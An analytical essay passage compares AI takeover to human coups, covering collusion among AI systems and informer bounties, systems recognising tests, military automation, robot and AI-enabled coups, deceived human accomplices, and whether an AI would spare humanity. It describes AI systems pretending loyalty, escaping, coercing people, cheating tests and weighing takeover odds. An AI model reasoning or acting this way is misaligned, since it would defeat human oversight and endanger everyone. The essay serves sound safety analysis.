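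Developers could also reward agents for informing on one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for any agent that flags suspicious behaviour, provided that an overseer verifies the report. If a loyal system in the original example earned a bounty of 5 whenever a takeover failed, its joining threshold would rise from 50% to 10/15, or 67%. A bounty would also make recruitment dangerous for plotting systems, as it is for Luttwak's plotters, because any system they approached could earn the bounty by betraying them. This works only if the informer wants the bounty, and a copy of the plotting systems may well prefer their goal. A system from another developer is probably a safer choice of informer.

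### Rivals and false opportunities

Systems from rival developers may have goals that conflict with each other as well as with human goals. Suppose a system would be slightly worse off under its rivals than under human rule, but worse off still if it opposed their takeover and lost. If b is −2 and the other values stay as they were, the joining threshold is 5/6, or 83%. The system would still join a takeover that looked almost certain to succeed, but it would be little use to plotters who needed help early on.

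Rivals might agree to divide the gains. A few of the Hugging Face agents made reciprocal deals to help with each other's work, though they were all trying to beat the same test. Partners in a takeover would have to trust each other after humans could no longer enforce agreements. Human plotters have this problem too, which is why Luttwak advises them to guard against a second coup as soon as the first succeeds.

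An AI system also must judge whether an opportunity is real. Officers sometimes worry that a fellow plotter works for the secret police, but developers can test an AI system with an entirely simulated coup. Suppose a system thinks a real takeover would have an 80% chance of success, but that there is a 50% chance it is in a test. If acting in the test would be as bad for the system as joining a failed takeover, its overall chance of success is only 40%, below the original threshold of 50%. Frequent and realistic tests could therefore deter a misaligned system.

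This protection weakens as AI systems get better at recognising tests. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his 2026 lectures that systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour accordingly. But if a takeover needs many participants, a system that is certain it is not in a test must still guess whether the others are certain too.

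## Could AI systems seize and keep a state?

AI systems that acted together would still need weapons, or armed people who obeyed them. Luttwak's plotters get both from the state, because they already hold commands and offices when the coup begins. In 2026, AI systems hold few such positions.

### What AI controls in 2026

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that people remotely controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine, and that the drones did not work together. Air and missile defence is more automated because people react too slowly. Since at least the 1980s, some systems have been able to shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew turns on an automatic mode. Scharre estimated that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence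 budget and expected swarms of cooperating drones to arrive over several decades.

In June 2026 President Trump directed the US armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued exactly two months after the proposal.

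These orders bring autonomous weapons under fewer authorities, though none of them puts an AI system in command of troops. Luttwak blames a similar merger of authorities in South Korea for Chun Doo Hwan's coup.

AI has more influence over what officers believe. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had been sent to intercept a Chinese ship because of an AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made this up. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes the CNN reporter as saying that the error "almost started a war", and adds that aircraft were apparently already in the air when human intelligence caught the mistake. At a hearing in Washington that month, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics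 warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A system that writes intelligence reports commands nobody, so its role is at most like that of a staff officer, but that role would still be useful to a plotter.

### The sceptic's case

Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI might want to overthrow a government by force. He sees three ways it could try: taking over the military's weapons, building its own, or getting the armed forces to stand down. To get them to stand down, it might threaten or persuade their leaders, or gain control of something as dangerous as the US nuclear arsenal.

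Steckler mainly objects that the military is unlikely to give AI enough control for a takeover. The United States military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, ships, tanks and small arms are mostly under physical guard and off the internet, and people operate them. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have pilots and use narrow AI, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

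To become vulnerable, the military would have to replace much of this equipment with technology that Steckler considers theoretical. It is slow to adopt even better equipment that already exists. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects the world to become much more alert to AI's risks during any such transition.

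Steckler admits that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of his three routes has four obstacles and that an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each one. If the obstacles are independent, each route has a 1 in 16 chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is about 18%. But if an AI clever enough to get past one obstacle would get past all the others too, that chance rises to 50%. Steckler's argument is therefore much weaker against an AI whose abilities would remove many obstacles at once.

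By Luttwak's count of the forces that matter, troops at bases abroad would hardly affect the first day of a coup because they are too far away. The plotters also wouldn't have to disable Steckler's helicopters if they could keep the crews waiting for orders. But this would work for only a few hours. Two million people would still have working weapons afterwards, and an AI that had taken Washington would have to stop them from retaking the city.

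Steckler also worries that talk of takeover alienates officials who might support measures against more immediate dangers. Many of those measures would also reduce the risk of takeover. Biddle (2026) likewise complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one.

### An army that depends on AI

Governments might remove Steckler's obstacles themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, describes a "sudden robot coup" in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other. Both countries are happy with their armies until the robots take power. Like the systems in Christiano's 2023 story, the robots would not need to be much smarter than people, and they could coordinate extremely well. Greenblatt thinks they might win even while the robot army still looked weaker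 than the human one, perhaps helped by cyberattacks that disrupted the response.

Governments would presumably want an off switch for their robots, but Greenblatt points out that the robots would have to be unable to tamper with it or shield themselves from the signal that triggers it. In a war, an enemy who learned the signal could also use it to shut down an army's robots.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, explains in Planned Obsolescence why governments might accept this dependence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Every military could eventually depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Cotra thinks the American and Chinese AI systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

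Cotra also describes a path that starts inside an AI company. In a passage that Steckler quotes, a rogue swarm of agents gains full control of the company's operations and of the AI systems it develops next. Governments and armies may depend on those systems, which would let the swarm seize "hard power". After the Hugging Face attack, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. If Steckler is right, the rest is much harder because it involves physical weapons.

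Steckler disagrees with Greenblatt and Cotra largely about how fast armies will change. His examples of horses and floppy disks are good evidence about ordinary procurement. A major war could speed procurement up because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, militaries never really know what works until they fight one. Even so, the robot coup is more plausible if AI progress is slower than Christiano now expects, or if a long period of rearmament precedes any takeover attempt.

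### Takeover without an army

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks a sufficiently capable AI would not need a robot army. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that Yudkowsky says little about killer robots because he wants to emphasise that something terrible would happen even without them, perhaps just four months later than it would with them.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky helped write, predicts that superintelligence will surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. It notes that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Lawfare, compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" fighting a modern military.

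On this view a coup is the wrong model, because an AI could defeat the cavalry regiment without infiltrating it or winning over its officers. The comparison could even be dangerous if it persuaded governments that keeping AI out of their armies would make them safe. Greenblatt considers it fairly plausible that a very superhuman AI could gain military power by secretly developing something like nanotechnology. An AI closer to human ability might instead escape, build up its own industry and release engineered diseases.

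The cavalry comparison leaves out the factories and fuel supplies behind a modern army, which took generations to build. An AI in a data centre starts with none. It can improve at Go by playing millions of games against itself, but developing new weapons requires materials and physical tests. Greenblatt acknowledges that an AI that killed most people could ruin itself unless it had robots or human loyalists to keep industry running. Superior technology also doesn't always bring control of a country. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that American air power failed in the war on Iran even with the help of AI, though no superintelligence took part.

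Greenblatt calls the value of intelligence in a takeover a big source of disagreement. If enough intelligence can substitute for factories, time and experiments, Yudkowsky is right that the army's loyalty hardly matters. Otherwise, an AI would have to get its weapons from people, and a coup is a better model of takeover.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

A human ruler needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the check that this dependence places on a ruler's power. Robots could replace the soldiers and AI systems the officials, and strikes would be ineffective if AI did the work. After a successful coup, the leader could replace even close allies.

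*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how an army might lose its ability to refuse orders, one layer at a time. In new air force designs, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace human wingmen who could have questioned an order. A lead drone might next receive a general objective, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide the work among a swarm. If this continued up the hierarchy, one person could command an entire army in which nobody could hesitate or object.

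Forethought uses the term "AI-enabled coup" for a seizure of power in which a small group uses AI systems in place of human supporters. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company secretly has each generation of AI systems make the next one loyal to him, and some of these systems eventually end up in the army.

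The plotters might not need most of the army. In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that secret control of 10% of the forces could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Developers might consider inaction a safe default for a military robot that is unsure whom to obey, but Luttwak's plotters rely on the same passivity.

In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems obey the wrong people, who end up ruling, whereas in an AI takeover the systems stop obeying people altogether and rule instead. Work on making AI obedient therefore reduces the risk of a takeover but can increase the risk of a coup. Christiano acknowledged this to Patel in 2023, saying that ordinary people have a lot of power even in a very authoritarian society because its rulers need so many of them, and that AI would make it easier for one person to run everything. Robots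 that can refuse unlawful orders would hinder a human plotter, but a misaligned system could use the same freedom to disobey for its own reasons.

Some precautions help against both coups by people using AI and takeovers by AI systems themselves. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and stop any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Torges similarly proposes limiting how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and making sure the systems don't all share a weakness. He expects commanders to accept this more readily than a rule requiring a second person to approve their orders, because it protects their control without restricting it.

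A coup that starts with human plotters could also end in an AI takeover. According to Forethought, plotters might unknowingly use misaligned AI systems that pretend to be loyal and then seize power for themselves. The plotters would have done the hardest work for the AI by getting it into the army and removing the people who could refuse to follow it.

### Human accomplices

Until robots can do all this work, an AI seeking power needs people's help. Christiano told Patel that in his median scenario many humans work with the AI systems, some willingly and others because the systems fool or coerce them. These people might operate equipment under the systems' direction, provide them with computers, or give them legal cover in a friendly jurisdiction.

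Patel objected that nobody would help if they understood the outcome, so the AI would have to deceive them. But Christiano thought a fair number of people might accept a takeover risk in the tens of percent, and that many might accept a guaranteed takeover if it were unclear whether the AI would kill anyone. Some people do not believe the risk is serious.

Willing helpers reintroduce the main danger of the conspiracy Luttwak describes, because any of them could report the plot. People the AI has fooled are safer accomplices, since someone who rents servers to what looks like an ordinary company doesn't know there is a plot to report. Officials in Luttwak's account are in much the same position when they serve a coup without knowing it.

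Soldiers are harder to deceive for long than a landlord. If an AI tricks a general into ordering the army to stand down, thousands of people still have to comply, and they may question the order when they see what is happening. A takeover before the military is automated would therefore still depend on human cooperation, a check that Forethought expects automation to remove. If the AI waits, it needs fewer people to cooperate, but people have more time to discover its plans.

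### After the seizure

An AI takeover is assumed to be permanent, whereas Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its plotters hold power for at least seven days. Human coups are hard to make permanent because a junta still depends on the country it rules, has foreign enemies and may face another coup.

Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. Much of society was dissatisfied with its rule, and soldiers belong to that society, whereas AI systems would have no such ties. If robots could not run mines, power stations and chip factories, AI systems would still need people to do so, and those people could strike. Once robots did the work, neither AI systems nor a human dictator with the same robots would face this limit.

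Other countries are a more lasting obstacle. A coup in Washington would leave China with its own army and nuclear weapons, and its government would have good reason to act before the AI became stronger. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress could give the leading country such an advantage that whoever seized that country could effectively control the rest of the world. Cotra's scenario, in which American and Chinese systems cooperate, would also remove the rival. Without either development, an AI that had seized one state could still lose it in a war.

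A second coup is less of a threat if the new regime consists of AI systems that share the same goals. A human ruler ages and has to trust ambitious subordinates, whereas AI systems can be copied and could pass their goals on indefinitely. But their own successors may threaten them. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might rush into a takeover for fear of being replaced by newer models with different preferences. If it won and then built better AI, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its developers had failed to solve. If it failed too, another AI might overthrow it, but this would not necessarily return power to humans.

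Human plotters usually have little reason to kill the population. Christiano told Patel that he had put the chance of humans being killed after an AI takeover at about 50%. He thought an AI's incentive to kill everyone would be quite weak, because it could destroy people's ability to fight and take almost everything they own while killing only a small fraction of them. He was also unimpressed by the argument that an AI would want the atoms in human bodies, since there aren't many of those atoms.

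Christiano's reasons for expecting deaths mostly involve war or indifference. The AI might use biological weapons because it could not win otherwise, or it might kill people to remove a remaining threat. It might also destroy the ecosystems people depend on, or decide that keeping them alive was not worth even a small sacrifice.

He gave two reasons why it might spare them. First, AI systems will probably have complicated motives, and a mild preference for not killing people would be enough when sparing them takes so few resources. Second, sparing people could be a kind of trade. An AI about to kill everyone could not be certain that its situation was real, because it might be in a simulation run by humans who had succeeded in building aligned AI and wanted to know which AI systems would have spared them. Those humans could reward the systems that would have with a tiny share of the universe.

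Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation, r the reward for sparing people there and k the cost of sparing them in reality. Sparing them pays when

qr > (1 − q)k, which rearranges to q > k/(r + k).

If r is a billionth of the universe and k is a trillionth, q needs to be only about 0.1%. But the AI must believe that the humans would run the simulation and keep their promise, and it must value a reward it would receive only if it were in the simulation. Patel's response was to hope that AI systems would fall for it.

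People's odds of survival probably also depend on how the AI takes power. Robots that already run the army could disarm people with relatively few deaths, much as successful plotters can take a capital without a battle. An escaped AI that had to defeat an intact human army would have more reason to use a biological weapon, and might kill most people before it took power.
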